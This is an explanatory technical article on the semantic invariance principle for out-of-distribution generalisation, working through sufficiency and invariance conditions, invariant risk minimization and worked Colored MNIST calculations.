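# The semantic invariance principle: when a representation generalises across environments

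## What the principle says

The semantic invariance principle is a machine learning rule about which features a classifier should use if it has to work on data from new places, times or sources. It requires that the features contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label, and that their relation to the label be the same wherever the data come from. Sui, Liu and colleagues named the principle in *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025). Their paper deals with graphs (networks of nodes and edges, such as molecules), but both conditions are older than the name and apply to any kind of input.

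### A classifier that learned the background

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which a neural network learns from labelled photographs to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the photographs stand in green pastures, and most camels stand in deserts. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

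Training can produce such a rule even though the animal's shape is a reliable cue in every picture. Lopez-Paz (2026) hypothesises in *Against All Likelihood* that training quickly finds a simple pattern that covers most of the examples, and the network then memorises the minority that contradict it. The network labels the few cows on sand in the training set correctly from memory, so training error falls to zero and does not reveal the shortcut.

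The training method in this story is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is what nearly everyone means by ordinary training. It pools all the training data D and picks the model parameters θ with the smallest average loss:

θ* = arg min over θ of the average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over all examples (x, y) in D

Here f_θ is the model and ℓ measures how bad its answer is. A low average loss is good evidence that the model will do well on future data of the same kind. Arjovsky's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. If its users give it more United Nations documents, it faces the familiar problem of generalising within one distribution. If they give it colloquial sentences, or just shorter ones, the distribution has shifted, and the low training error is much weaker evidence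 that it will translate well.

An environment is a setting the data come from, such as a country, a hospital or a year. Each environment e has its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, written P^e(X, Y). The training environments are those for which there are data, and they are a subset of all the environments in which someone may use the model.

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in the first and 90% in the second. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that cows and camels are equally common and that 80% of the camels are on sand in the first country and 90% in the second. Then a green background means a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. Now suppose that in a third, coastal country only 10% of the cows are on grass and 10% of the camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the background is right 10%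 of the time there. The only sign in the training data that the background was unreliable was the small difference between 0.8 and 0.9, and ERM discards it by pooling the two countries into one dataset with a probability of 0.85. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the common practice of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets loses information in the same way.

The goal, then, is a model f whose worst result over all environments is as good as possible:

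minimise over f the maximum over all e of R^e(f)

where R^e(f) is the average loss of f in environment e. Without further assumptions this is hopeless, as Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out. Whatever two-class model a method produces, one can imagine an environment in which every label is the opposite of the model's answer. Something has to stay the same between environments, and one has to say what.

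The semantic invariance principle is about representations. A representation is a function Φ of the input, and the classifier receives only its output. Given a photograph of an animal, one Φ might output the average colour and another the animal's outline. The outline is a stable feature because its relation to the label is the same in all environments. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in some environments but has a different relation to it in others.

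### The two conditions

Sui and colleagues state the principle for a graph G with a label Y. An optimal model, they write, should satisfy:

1. Sufficiency condition: Y = ω(h(Φ(G))) + ε, where ε is random noise independent of G.
2. Invariance condition: P^e(Y | Φ(G)) = P^e′(Y | Φ(G)) for all environments e and e′ in ℰ.

(The original puts a star on Φ, h and ω to mark the optimal versions.)

In the first line, Φ takes the whole graph and returns the part the model will use. If the task is to predict whether a molecule is acidic, a good Φ returns the carboxyl group, −COOH, and drops the rest. The encoder h turns that part into a vector of numbers, and the classifier ω turns the vector into a label, so the whole model is the composition f = ω∘h∘Φ. The term ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Since ε is independent of G, no other part of the molecule can help to predict it. If another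 part did help, Φ would have dropped something it should have kept.

In the second line, P^e(Y | Φ(G)) is the distribution of the label among graphs from environment e that share a given value of Φ(G), and ℰ is the set of all environments. This distribution must not depend on e. Among molecules with the same extracted group, the share of acids must be the same in every laboratory's collection.

Nothing here depends on G being a graph. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, had already stated the same pair for an arbitrary input X, and they also give a more compact way to write invariance. Treat the environment itself as a random variable E. The invariance condition then becomes

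Y ⊥ E | Φ(X)

which reads "Y is independent of E given Φ(X)". Once Φ(X) is known, finding out where the example came from is of no further use in predicting the label. The background fails this test: someone who knows only that a photograph is green should put the chance of a cow at 0.85, and should move to 0.9 on hearing that it comes from the second country. Someone who knows the outline of the animal has no reason to ask about the country.

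Sufficiency has a matching form, Y ⊥ X | Φ(X), which means that, given the representation, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label. Ahuja and colleagues call features of this kind fully informative. This form is more useful for classification, because additive noise is a poor fit for class labels. Suppose a label is either 0 or 1. If the model outputs 0.2, the leftover ε is −0.2 or 0.8, and if it outputs 0.7, the leftover is −0.7 or 0.3. The distribution of ε then depends on the input, which the strict condition forbids. Read literally, the strict form lets a 0/1 label depend on the input only if Φ(X) determines the label completely. (Sui and colleagues seem to accept this, since they describe a label that the features completely determine.) The conditional form also allows less restrictive models, such as the one Ahuja and colleagues study, in which the stable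 features determine a class that is then flipped at random with a constant probability.

In this literature, "invariant representation" sometimes means something else. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025), for example, writes the constraint as independence between the representation and the environment, with no mention of the label. This requires each feature value to be equally common in every environment, and the outline of the animal can fail that requirement. In a country where nine photographs in ten show cows, cow outlines are more common than elsewhere, although a cow outline still indicates a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that, for this reason, methods that match the distribution of features across environments can enforce the wrong type of invariance.

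### Why the conditions would carry over

Suppose that Φ satisfies both conditions and that an input x arrives from a new environment. Then

P^new(Y | X = x) = P^new(Y | Φ(x)) = P^train(Y | Φ(x))

The first equality is sufficiency and the second is invariance. The left-hand side is what the best possible classifier for the new environment would need to know, and one can estimate the right-hand side from the training data. A classifier that learns the right-hand side is therefore the best one for the new environment, even without labelled examples from it. If only invariance holds, the predictions remain trustworthy but may ignore useful information. For example, a representation that maps every photograph to the same value can satisfy invariance but is useless. If only sufficiency holds, the classifier has the right information but may attach the wrong probabilities to it.

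The argument also implicitly assumes that the training data contain examples with the same value of Φ(x), since P^train(Y | Φ(x)) can't be estimated without them. If every training photograph shows the animal from the side, an aerial photograph gives a value of Φ that doesn't occur in the training data. This requirement is called support overlap, where the support is the set of values that occur with positive probability. Arjovsky and colleagues include it in their account of invariance by comparing environments only at feature values that occur in both.

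How much overlap a method needs depends on the task. Ahuja and colleagues show that linear regression needs none, since a fitted line extends past the data. In linear classification, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee success if the stable features take new values in new environments. When the classes separate cleanly in training, many boundaries fit equally well, and the data cannot identify the true one. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) finds that requiring overlap is stronger than necessary. Roughly, it is enough that every linear rule that fits the stable features in training also fits them in the new environment, which can happen even when the values are new. Some assumption of this kind is still needed, and the two conditions do not supply it.

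### Where the conditions come from

The invariance condition began as a tool for finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a target Y, a list of candidate variables and data from several experimental settings. They look for a subset S of the variables such that

Y^e = g(X_S^e, ε^e), with ε^e independent of X_S^e

where the function g and the distribution of the noise are the same in every setting. They prove that this amounts to the distribution of Y given X_S being identical across settings. The direct causes of Y form such a subset, provided that nobody intervenes on Y itself. The underlying idea goes back further, and they trace it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who wrote about the "autonomy" of causal relations in 1944.

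In this version the noise only has to be independent of the chosen variables, whereas Sui and colleagues require it to be independent of the entire input. If one of the input variables is an effect of Y, as a symptom is of a disease, it provides information about Y that the causes don't. The causes then pass the test of Peters and colleagues but fail the 2025 sufficiency condition.

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Mateo Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applied the idea to prediction rather than explanation. They proved that predicting from an invariant subset of the variables is optimal when an adversary picks the new task, and they expected that functions of the variables might work where subsets do not. This matters for photographs, where the variables are pixels and no subset of pixels causes an animal to be a cow.

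Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, takes the step. In their definition, a representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor w∘Φ across a set of environments if a single classifier w on top of Φ is optimal in all of them at once:

w ∈ arg min over w̄ of R^e(w̄∘Φ), for every e in the set

Whether a feature passes depends on the loss. A classifier that outputs only a class would label green backgrounds "cow" in both training countries, so the background would pass. A classifier that outputs probabilities should give green backgrounds a cow probability of 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other, so no single w is optimal in both and the background fails. For squared error and cross-entropy (the standard loss for predicted probabilities), the definition amounts to requiring that environments have the same mean of Y given Φ(X) wherever they share feature values.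 This is a little weaker than the invariance condition, because the noise around the mean may differ between environments. For a 0/1 label, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the two conditions are the same. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, now writes the definition for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X). Finding such a Φ is a hard optimisation problem, so in practice researchers replace the definition with a penalty.

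Papers on learning from data with unknown environments came to give sufficiency equal weight with invariance. After Liu and colleagues in 2021, *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) applied both conditions to graphs, for the task of labelling single nodes, calling them the "invariance condition" and the "sufficiency condition". At the NeurIPS conference the same year, *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) gave a version for whole graphs, which is the same as the 2025 definition except for the letters used.

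Sui and colleagues renamed the pair of properties and, less visibly, changed its status. The earlier papers assume that a Φ with both properties exists, whereas Sui and colleagues treat the pair as a standard that a model should meet. They still rely on that assumption, because no model can meet the standard if the data contain no such features.

Sui and colleagues use "semantic space" to mean the space of graph representations, the vectors that the encoder h produces, as opposed to the space of the graphs themselves. "Semantic" here doesn't refer to the meaning of words. The label is slightly loose, since Φ(G) in their definition is still a piece of a graph, but it fits what the methods do in practice. A direct test of invariance would attach the same −COOH group to many different molecular skeletons and check that the prediction stays the same. Realistic artificial graphs are hard to make,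 so most methods mix and compare the vectors instead. The same paper adds a second principle, structural invariance, based on comparing the extracted subgraphs directly.

### All environments, or only those in the data

The definition covers every environment in ℰ, including unseen ones. Sui and colleagues note that in practice ℰ is just the set of training environments. A method can therefore accept features other than the stable ones, including what they call stable-environmental features, whose relation to the label happens not to change in training. Lopez-Paz observes that even the check on the training environments is approximate, because each one supplies only finitely many examples.

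Liu and colleagues state as a theorem that every representation that is invariant across all environments is also invariant across the training environments, but the converse can fail. Their example uses photographs of cats and dogs, taken on grass or by water and signed by one of two photographers, Irma and Eric. In both of the two training collections, 90% of the cats are by water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. In the first, 90% of the cats carry Irma's signature, and in the second, 90% carry Eric's. The signature fails the invariance condition because the same signature indicates cats in one collection and dogs in the other. The background satisfies the condition because a photograph taken by water shows a cat with probability 0.9 in both.

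Yet each collection mixes two batches, a larger one in which every cat is by water and a smaller one in which every cat is on grass. If the batches had been treated as four separate training environments, the background would have failed as well.

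## Coloured digits: a representation can be invariant without being sufficient

Colored MNIST is a small artificial dataset whose makers chose every probability in it, so anyone can check the two conditions by hand. Arjovsky and colleagues built it to test IRM. They started from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and treated each image as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
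2. Flip the preliminary label with probability 0.25. The result is Y, the label that a classifier has to predict.
3. Copy Y into a colour code, and flip the code with probability p.
4. Paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The environments differ only in the colour error p, which is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes a version with 30,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment.

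The colour depends on the label after any flip, so it carries information about whether a flip happened. A 7 whose label became 0 is usually green in the training data, and the pen strokes contain no information about the flip.

*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that the coloured image contains the same information as the digit and its colour. The only information the drawn digit gives about Y is the preliminary label, called "shape" below. So for predicting Y, an image amounts to two bits, shape and colour.

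### What shape and colour predict

Suppose that the two halves of the digits are equally common, which is nearly true of MNIST. An image with shape 1 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in every environment, because the flip rate never changes. Those are odds of 3 to 1. Once the label is fixed, the colour doesn't depend on the digit, so Bayes' rule just multiplies the odds by a factor for the colour. For red, the factor is

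P(red | Y=1) / P(red | Y=0) = (1 − p) / p

which is 4 in the first training environment, 9 in the second and 1/9 in the test environment. The odds for a red digit of shape 1 are therefore 12 to 1, 27 to 1 and 1 to 3. Green divides by the same factor.

| Known about the image | P(Y=1), training 1 | P(Y=1), training 2 | P(Y=1), test |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| shape 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
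| red | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| shape 1 and red | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| shape 1 and green | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The last row shows why ordinary training goes wrong here. When shape and colour disagree, colour matches the label more often in both training environments. A classifier that must name one class therefore maximises its training accuracy by always following the colour and using the shape only to adjust its confidence. It will be right 80% and 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. (Networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM scored 17% there.) A classifier that follows the shape is right 75% of the time in all three environments.

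The table shows which of the two conditions each of four representations meets, and how many bits of information each carries about the label.

| Φ(X) | Invariance | Sufficiency | Bits, training 1 | Bits, training 2 | Bits, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | met | failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shape | met | failed | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| colour | failed | failed | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| shape and colour | failed | met | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

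The right-hand columns give the mutual information, I(Y; Φ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Φ), where the entropy H is the average uncertainty in bits. Without the image, both labels are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Given the shape, one label has a probability of 75% and the entropy falls to 0.81 bits, so shape provides 0.19 bits of information. In the second training environment, shape and colour agree in 70% of images. The odds are then 27 to 1 in favour of the label they both indicate, which leaves 0.22 bits of uncertainty. In the other 30%, they disagree, and the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the label that colour indicates, which leaves 0.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.40 bits, so shape and colour together provide 0.60 bits of information.

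No row meets both conditions, and neither does any other Φ. There are four combinations of shape and colour, and a representation can group them in fifteen ways, treating the combinations within a group as the same. Any group containing a single combination fails the invariance condition, since the probability changes from 0.92 to 0.96 or from 0.43 to 0.25 (or the complements of these). That leaves the constant, shape, colour, and a representation that records only whether shape and colour agree. Colour fails, and agreement passes but carries 0 bits of information about the label. So shape is the best invariant representation of these images, and it falls 0.41 bits short of sufficiency in the second training environment.

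The semantic invariance principle requires a Φ that satisfies both conditions, but the conditions conflict on this dataset, so no such Φ exists.

Colour carries 0.53 bits of information about the label both when it agrees with the label 90% of the time and when it agrees 10% of the time. Mutual information measures the strength of a relation but not its direction, so equal mutual information across environments does not show that P^e(Y | Φ(X)) is the same. Other measures can miss a reversal too. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) studies a training objective that rewards representations in which the classes are compact and well separated. Its version of invariance requires one coding operator, a summary of that geometry, to be optimal in every training environment. The paper shows that the same operator can remain optimal when the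 relation between representation and label reverses.

### How the two conditions relate

In its general form, sufficiency is Y ⊥ X | Φ(X). Sufficiency and invariance can each be easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying both at once is difficult. The identity map is always sufficient because it passes on the whole input. A constant Φ is invariant whenever the label frequencies are the same in every environment, as they are in Colored MNIST.

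A similar problem arises in neuroscience. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) examines how to tell whether a population of neurons represents probabilities. Testing for sufficiency alone doesn't work, because a "copycat" network that merely relays its input would pass. The paper proposes also requiring the representation to be minimal, meaning that it keeps nothing it doesn't need. This requirement would not remove colour in Colored MNIST, because colour helps predict the label in training. In the second training environment, the four combinations of shape and colour give four different probabilities for the label, so a minimal sufficient representation still has to distinguish all of them.

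The strict form that Sui and colleagues use behaves differently. It requires Y = g(Φ(X)) + ε with ε independent of X, where g is the encoder and classifier combined. They write g without an environment index, so one function serves all environments. If the noise also has the same distribution in all of them, then for any threshold t and any value v of the representation

P^e(Y ≤ t | Φ(X) = v) = P(ε ≤ t − g(v))

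The right-hand side does not contain e, so the distribution of Y given Φ(X) is the same in every environment, which is the invariance condition. On this reading, the second line of the definition follows from the first. Invariance is a separate condition only if the noise can differ between environments, as when one hospital has a less accurate instrument than another. The definition leaves this open, since it describes ε only as random noise independent of G.

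The strict form also allows no noise in a 0/1 label that depends on the input. Colored MNIST has a 25% label flip rate, so no representation of the image, not even the whole image, satisfies the strict form.

The flipping model of Ahuja and colleagues allows noise that is independent of both the stable and the spurious features. Colored MNIST nearly fits, because its label is the shape flipped with probability 0.25, but the flips are not independent of colour. In the second training environment, the label of a digit with shape 1 has been flipped with probability 0.04 if the digit is red and 0.75 if it is green.

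At the other extreme is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between environments but P(Y | X) stays the same. The identity map then meets both conditions, so the principle gives no reason to drop anything. In a closing dialogue in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, two fictional students suggest that many datasets labelled by people are close to this case. Annotators label what they see in the image, and if they do so in the same way everywhere, the relation from pixels to labels doesn't change. One of the students concludes that this explains why ERM is so good at supervised learning. Their counterexample is an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient, because that label doesn't come from the image.

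Covariate shift doesn't make the shortcut problem go away, however. Ahuja and colleagues give a two-feature example in which the label equals a stable bit x₁, with no noise, and a spurious bit x₂ agrees with x₁ more than half the time. Consider linear classifiers that answer 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ (w₁ + w₂)/2

Every choice with w₁ greater than |w₂| makes no errors on any combination of the two bits. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75, so x₁ alone decides the answer when x₂ is 0 or 1. But if a new environment contains an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, the left-hand side is 2.5 and the classifier wrongly answers 1. Even infinitely many training environments of the same kind wouldn't help, because all these classifiers would still make no errors on them. The whole input satisfies both conditions in this example, but the classifier fails because x₂ takes a value that never occurred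 in training.

### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja and colleagues sort datasets by whether a stable feature can also be sufficient. Let Φ* extract features that have some predictive value and for which the expected label, given their values, is the same in all environments.

- The invariant features are fully informative if Y ⊥ X | Φ*(X) in every environment.
- They are partially informative if this fails in at least one environment.

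In the original Colored MNIST, the stable feature, shape, is only partially informative about the label, because colour adds 0.21 bits of information in the first training environment and 0.41 in the second. Ahuja and colleagues compare this dataset with a covariate-shift version that has no label noise. In that version, shape determines the label and is therefore fully informative, so colour can't add anything, however strongly it correlates with the label.

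IRM does far better than ERM on the original dataset but no better on the covariate-shift version, even though only the covariate-shift version has representations that meet both conditions. Shape alone meets both there, and so does the whole image, colour included, because P(Y | X) is the same in every environment. The invariance constraint therefore does not rule out colour. On the original dataset, any representation that lets colour affect the predicted probability violates the constraint, which pushes IRM towards shape.

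A minimal sufficient representation, by contrast, drops colour on the covariate-shift version, because doing so loses no information about the label. On the original, as shown above, it keeps colour. Each requirement therefore handles the case that the other misses, which fits a result that Ahuja and colleagues prove for linear models. They show that combining invariance with a limit on how much information the representation carries works whether the stable features are fully or partially informative, given suitable overlap between the training and test data.

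Ahuja and colleagues think that most datasets labelled by people are fully informative, since annotators decide what a digit is by looking at the digit. They allow an exception for blurred images, where an annotator may use the background to guess the object. The X-ray with a biopsy label may well be partially informative too. A tumour could leave traces in the image that depend on the scanner, and those traces would help to predict the biopsy result even after accounting for the stable signs.

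The semantic invariance principle in its 2025 form is a principle for the fully informative case. Its authors' own example belongs there, because the −COOH group is supposed to settle whether a molecule is acidic. The assumption also enters a later definition in the same paper. Sui and colleagues call a part Ĝ of a graph an "estimated stable feature" if, on the training distribution,

E[Y | Ĝ] = E[Y | G]

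The paper then defines a minimal set of such features and states that it equals the true stable features. But the equation expresses sufficiency in terms of averages and doesn't mention environments. On Colored MNIST, shape alone fails the equation because E[Y | shape] differs from E[Y | shape and colour]. Shape and colour together satisfy it, and neither can be removed, so colour would count as part of the minimal stable set. The definition works as intended only when the stable features predict the average of Y as well as the whole input does.

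### Restating sufficiency as maximal information

Researchers often write the two conditions in terms of mutual information, which suggests quantities to train for. Wu and colleagues state in a lemma that, for a representation r, a label y and an environment e, invariance is equivalent to I(y; e | r) = 0. They also state that sufficiency, in the strict form y = c*(r) + n with independent noise n, is equivalent to I(y; r) being maximal.

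The claim about invariance is right, because conditional mutual information is zero exactly when y is independent of e given r. The claim about sufficiency needs more care. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Y; X) = I(Y; Φ(X)) + I(Y; X | Φ(X))

The left-hand side doesn't depend on Φ, so I(Y; Φ(X)) is maximal exactly when the last term is zero, that is, when Y ⊥ X | Φ(X). Maximal information is therefore equivalent to the general form of sufficiency, which is weaker than the strict form. In Colored MNIST, the whole image has maximal information about Y, but no representation satisfies the strict form.

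The proof of the lemma goes wrong at two points. To show that the strict form implies maximal information, Wu and colleagues imagine a better representation, which consists of r and some extra information r̄, and then write

I(y; r, r̄) = I(c*(r); r, r̄) = I(c*(r); r) = I(y; r)

The first and last steps replace the label y by its noise-free part c*(r). If the noise is independent of the whole input, the conclusion still holds, by the chain rule. If the noise is independent only of r, the conclusion can be false, as in Colored MNIST, where r is shape and the noise flips the label instead of being added to it. The noise-free part of the label is then shape itself, so shape alone gives the full 1 bit of information about it, and adding colour gives no more. For the actual label in the second training environment, shape and colour together give 0.60 bits, while shape alone gives 0.19. Dropping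 the noise hides this difference because colour helps to detect the flips.

The proof of the other direction supposes that r has maximal information but isn't sufficient, and then assumes that some other r′ satisfies the strict form. There may be no such r′. Even if there is, r and r′ may both have maximal information, in which case there is no contradiction.

One can fix all this by using the general form, but a more practical problem remains. If "maximal" means maximal among all representations, the identity map always qualifies, and in Colored MNIST every representation that qualifies lets colour in. The two requirements are then incompatible. They become useful when one of them limits the search for the other:

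maximise I(Y; Φ(X)) over all Φ with I(Y; E | Φ(X)) = 0

Of the representations discussed above, only the constant, agreement and shape satisfy the constraint. Shape is the solution because it carries 0.19 bits of information about Y, while the other two carry none. This problem has a solution whether or not any Φ is sufficient, and if an invariant and sufficient Φ exists, solving the problem finds one. The ideal version of IRM has the same structure, because it minimises training error among the representations for which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. With cross-entropy as the loss, the lowest error achievable with Φ is H(Y | Φ), so minimising error is equivalent to maximising information.

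Wu and colleagues also prove that a representation with both properties solves the worst-case problem of doing as well as possible in the least favourable environment. They construct an environment in which the rest of the input is unrelated to the label, so no model can benefit from it. For the coloured digits, this environment has a colour error of 0.5. No classifier can have an average cross-entropy below 0.81 bits there, and a classifier that uses shape alone has 0.81 bits in every environment. Shape alone is therefore the best choice for the worst case if that environment is possible. If the colour error were certain to stay between 0.1 and 0.2, discarding colour would be a mistake, because a classifier with the first training environment's probabilities would never do worse than 0.60 bits.

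The same paper contains a useful way to count the cost of failing each condition. In any environment, the loss beyond the unavoidable minimum is at most the sum of two terms. One is the information about the label that the representation drops, and the other is the mismatch between the classifier's probabilities and the true P^e(Y | Φ(X)). (For a representation without randomness, the sum is exact.) Take two classifiers that have learned the correct probabilities in the second training environment, and move them to the test environment:

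| Classifier | Information dropped | Mismatch | Excess loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses shape | 0.41 bits | 0 | 0.41 bits |
| uses shape and colour | 0 | 2.05 bits | 2.05 bits |

In the second training environment, the mismatch is zero for both classifiers, so the one that uses colour has a loss 0.41 bits lower. In the test environment, its total loss is 2.45 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from ignoring the image and always answering 50:50. In this example, a failure of sufficiency adds a moderate, predictable loss, but the loss from a failure of invariance can't be determined from the training data.

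### Other meanings of "sufficiency"

In research on algorithmic fairness, "sufficiency" is the name of the other condition. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, call a score f(X) sufficient with respect to a group attribute A, such as race or gender, if

E[Y | f(X)] = E[Y | f(X), A]

This means that once the score is known, group membership gives no further help in predicting the outcome. If the environment replaces the group and the representation replaces the score, this becomes, for a 0/1 label, the invariance condition Y ⊥ E | Φ(X). Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) make the connection explicit in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, where they use the term "group sufficiency". A reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake a theorem about one condition for a theorem about the other.

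In the fairness version, Creager and colleagues use the group sufficiency gap to measure how badly a classifier fails. The gap is the average difference between two environments in the expected label, given the classifier's score. For a classifier that uses only colour, they calculate a gap of 0.1 between the two training environments of Colored MNIST, because the expected label is 0.8 and 0.9 for one colour and 0.2 and 0.1 for the other. Shape has a gap of zero. The gap for colour is 0.8 between the second training environment and the test environment, but an invariance method has access only to the training environments, where the gap is 0.1.

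Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that ordinary training tends to produce approximate sufficiency in their sense without any special effort. They measure how far the expected label given the score and the group lies, on average, from the expected label given the score alone. For squared error, this gap is at most

4 √(L(f) − L*)

where L(f) is the error of the score and L* is the error of the best possible score that may also use the group. At first sight this contradicts Colored MNIST, where ordinary training fails. The numbers show that it doesn't. The best predictor for the two training environments pooled in equal parts uses both shape and colour, and it exceeds L* by only about 0.003. The theorem then guarantees a gap of at most 0.21, and the actual gap is 0.04. So ERM comes close to meeting the condition on the training environments, and still fails in the test. Approximate invariance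 between groups that are present in the data may be good enough for fairness towards those groups. It is weak evidence about an environment where the relation has reversed.

Fairness researchers contrast sufficiency with two other criteria, which also have counterparts in work on distribution shift. Independence requires Φ(X) to have the same distribution in every environment. Separation requires Φ(X) to have the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label. Shape satisfies both in Colored MNIST. Colour satisfies independence because half of the digits are red in every environment, so a method that enforced only independence would not rule out colour. Colour fails separation because the share of red digits among images with label 1 is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other.

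Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on separation could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the frequencies of digits and labels happen not to vary across environments. If they do vary, which condition shape satisfies depends on whether the change starts with the digits or the labels. Suppose that 80% of the digits in a new environment have shape 1 and that the flip rate stays at 0.25. Then P(Y=1 | shape 1) is still 0.75, but P(shape 1 | Y=1) rises from 0.75 to 0.92, so shape passes the invariance condition and fails separation. Now suppose instead that the label is generated first, that 80% of the labels are 1, and that the shape matches the label 75% of the time. Then P(shape 1 | Y=1) stays at 0.75 and P(Y=1 | shape 1) rises to 0.92, so shape passes separation and fails invariance.

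Experiments in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) support this with three variants of the coloured digits. The paper uses "sufficiency" in the fairness sense. On one variant, both sufficiency and separation reduced the test error. On another, where the environment directly affects which digits appear, sufficiency worked but separation failed. On the third, separation was the only criterion that reduced the test error without discarding the whole image. Which criterion to enforce depends on how the environment, the label and the image influence one another.

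Sufficiency also has a causal meaning. Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, call a representation non-spurious if it captures sufficient causes of the label. A dog's face is enough to make "dog" the right label for a picture, but grass is not, however often dogs appear on grass. They measure this with Judea Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which is roughly the probability that adding the feature would have produced the label in cases where both are absent. Their method works with a single dataset and doesn't need environments.

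On Colored MNIST, shape has a probability of sufficiency of 1. For example, a 3 with label 0 also had a preliminary label of 0, so no flip occurred. If the writer had drawn a 7 instead and nothing else had changed, the label would have been 1. Shape reaches this maximum even though it carries only 0.19 of the 0.60 bits that shape and colour together carry about the label in the second training environment. Repainting a green digit red never changes its label, so the probability of sufficiency of colour is 0.

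## Two binary features: training for invariance with the IRM penalty

With only two bits of input, one can list every representation of the coloured digits and keep the best invariant one. A network that receives pixels has no such list, so the two conditions have to become a quantity that gradient descent can minimise. Arjovsky and colleagues start from a constrained problem:

minimise over Φ and w the sum over training environments e of R^e(w∘Φ)
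subject to w ∈ arg min over w̄ of R^e(w̄∘Φ), for every training environment e

The first line promotes sufficiency, and the second promotes invariance by applying the paper's definition of an invariant predictor to the training environments. The problem has two levels because checking a single candidate Φ requires minimising over classifiers separately in every environment, and the search over Φ would have to repeat this at every step.

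### From a constraint to a penalty

A natural shortcut is to drop the constraint and charge the model for the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show why this fails with a small regression problem:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. X₁ is the stable feature, and X₂ is spurious because its relation to Y depends on σ². Let Φ output X₁ and c·X₂. The correct value of c is 0. If c is small but nonzero, the best classifier in each environment recovers X₂ by putting a very large weight on c·X₂. The distance therefore grows without limit as c approaches 0 and drops only at exactly 0, so gradient descent moves c away from 0.

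The gradient of the risk with respect to w is a better measure. It is zero when w is optimal, and it changes smoothly with c. One loophole remains: dividing Φ by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w at the number 1, which makes Φ the entire predictor. The result is IRMv1, the practical form of IRM:

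minimise over Φ the sum over e of R^e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²

The derivative measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment e. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

This is a much weaker test than the original constraint. For squared error (with the usual factor of ½), the derivative equals

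E^e[(Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X)] = sum over outputs h of P^e(h) · h · (h − E^e[Y | Φ(X) = h])

The original constraint would require every bracket on the right to be zero, so in every environment the mean label must be h whenever the model outputs h. IRMv1 only requires the weighted sum to be zero, so an output that is too high can offset another that is too low. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed this gap and left open whether the two terms would rule out every non-invariant predictor.

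Even the original constraint compares only means. In the regression problem, given X₁, Y has mean X₁ in both training environments, but its variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other. X₁ therefore satisfies the constraint but fails the invariance condition. Arjovsky and colleagues allow this on purpose, since a noisier measurement of Y doesn't change the best prediction. The stricter test of Peters and colleagues would reject X₁ here. Under the weaker condition, a margin of error estimated in one environment may be wrong in the next.

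### What the first experiments found

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on Colored MNIST and reported these average accuracies over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best invariant predictor (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |

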